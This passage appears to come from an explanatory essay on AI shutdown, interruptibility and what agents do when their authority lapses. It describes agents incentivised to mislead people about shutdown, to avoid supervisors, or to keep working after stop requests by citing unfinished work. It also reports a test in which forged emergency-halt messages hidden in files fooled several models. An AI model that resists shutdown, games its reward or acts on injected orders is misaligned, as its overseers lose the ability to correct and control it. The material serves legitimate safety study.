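If the agent gets 2 points for being shut down, it does better by misleading people. At 10 points, it gains nothing by misleading them, but a higher reward would give it a reason to get itself shut down. At 20 points, for example, spending the same effort to raise the chance of shutdown to 90% would increase its expected score from 15 to 18.9.

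A more general version of this balance adjusts the score for shutting down so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not it is shut down. Soares and colleagues found two faults in it. First, the agent wouldn't accept even a slightly lower score to make the machines it builds obey the shutdown button. A payments agent with this fault wouldn't give its Monday email job an off switch if doing so lowered its score at all. Second, the agent may try to avoid bad news by arranging its own shutdown. If a coin toss is worth 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, the agent gains by building an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands on tails. Because it counts only the outcomes in which the button isn't pressed, it then expects 10 points instead of 5.

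Learning from experience can create a similar problem. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. An agent could learn to avoid its supervisors in the same way.

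Their remedy is for the robot to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already do this. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming that the robot will make the best choice next, even if a person forces it to do something else. A related method, Sarsa, learns from what actually happens next, so it needs a small change. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which developers also use to train language models, among those that need modification to be safely interruptible.

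Under this remedy, an agent expects no interruptions, so it has no reason to prepare for one and wouldn't follow the reserve rule as its authority ran out. Orseau and Armstrong recognize this problem in their conclusion. If an interruption is due at 2 a.m., they want the agent to accept it and to arrange its tasks so that the interruption does little harm. They say this may require a completely different solution.

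"Finish first" can also become a way to delay shutdown. Near the end of a task, the agent has more work to lose by stopping and less left to do, so continuing seems more attractive just before the final step, which may be irreversible. In recent tests, several models sometimes kept working after a request to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that some did so even after verifying the request, citing unfinished work.

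An agent with no bias toward finishing can still misjudge W. Suppose it estimates W at $10,000 when the true figure is $50,000. Its threshold for halting rises from 4% to 20%, so at a p of 10% it continues, at an expected cost of $5,000, when halting would have cost $2,000. If 5,000 copies of the same model each make this mistake once, they add $15 million to the expected loss. Anthropic says Claude should be cautious about acting independently partly because its errors can be duplicated across conversations. It also notes that Claude often has limited context, may be unable to verify what it reads, and can reach a harmful conclusion through a series of plausible steps.

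Overconfidence makes these errors harder to correct, because an agent that is certain has no reason to ask. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot whose human sometimes makes mistakes leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a programmer's error in describing the possible goals can remove a system's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

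The agent often knows best which step is unfinished and what could go wrong, so it should report both. The principal, or the developer if the principal has said nothing, should decide how much risk is acceptable and which protective actions the agent may take. The receiving service can then refuse any other action.

### Someone who cuts authority to cause harm

The model so far covers only lapses caused by a fault or by the principal's decision. An attacker could also cause a lapse and choose when it happens. Suppose an agent spends 10 hours updating a company's network, and for two minutes of that time there is no firewall (a filter that blocks unwanted traffic). Halting would cost $60,000 during those two minutes and nothing at any other time. A random fault has a 1 in 300 chance of falling in the gap, so the average harm is $200. An attacker who can see the agent's progress and cut its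 authority at will causes the full $60,000 in harm every time.

An agent that continued whenever stopping looked harmful would defeat this attacker but help another, who could invent an emergency to keep a dismissed agent working. Closing the gap, for example by starting the new firewall before removing the old one, protects against both attackers. If the agent's authority ends while neither firewall is running, the narrow default would not let it finish the update, but would let it block all traffic to protect the company until someone can check what happened.

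Attackers can also forge an order to stop. Biyani and colleagues hid messages in files and query results that models read during their tasks. The messages claimed that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt. Each model encountered 32 of them and had no way to verify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times, Grok 4.6 stopped 15 times, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 12 times, Claude Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped. The models that stopped most readily for genuine requests were generally the easiest to fool. In their main tests, Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a tool that checks whether a request carries the trusted operator's signature.

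Without such a tool, an agent should require less proof for an order to stop than for an order to continue. With H at $2,000 and W at $50,000, it should ignore a stop order only if it is more than 96% sure the order is forged. Anthropic similarly lets Claude be less wary of unverified messages that ask it to be more cautious. This works when stopping does little harm. In the crane and missing firewall examples, a forged order to stop could do as much damage as a forged order to continue, so the agent needs a way to verify both.

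### An owner who never returns

An agent waiting for an answer may never get one. The longer the owner stays silent, the less likely they are to be merely busy. Suppose 99% of owners who fall silent are busy and 1% have gone for good, and that a busy owner has a 90% chance of replying each day. After three days, only 0.1% of the busy owners would still be silent. The chance that the owner has gone is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 91%.

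An agent can set a limit on how long to hold a task by comparing the cost of holding it with the cost of ending it. Suppose holding costs $100 a day for rented servers, and ending the task costs $2,000 in lost work. If the agent holds for 20 days and then ends the task, the total cost is at most $4,000, and never more than twice what the cheapest choice would have cost in hindsight. No other fixed limit guarantees a smaller multiple. With a five-day limit, for example, the owner might return on day six, and one more day of holding would have avoided the $2,000 loss.

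An agent is still waiting if it only keeps things as they are and makes no new commitments. Once it has to renew a server contract, negotiate with a supplier or decide which bill to pay first, it is running the owner's business without permission, which can happen long before the money runs out. The shutdown timer in OpenAI's 2025 rules would end the wait, but the rules do not set its length, and the right length would be very different for an agent keeping a drone hovering than for one handling unpaid invoices.

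Without prior instructions, a sensible default is for the agent to wait until it reaches the cost limit or would have to make a new commitment, whichever comes first. Many tasks don't need the agent to stay that long. The payments agent, for example, can hand over its list and shut down on the first day, because unsent payments stay unsent without supervision.

Physical hazards are harder to handle, because an agent that is keeping a furnace from overheating can't safely stop when its authorization lapses. It should do only that job and start looking for someone else to take over, such as the site's emergency contact, well before it stops trying to reach the owner.
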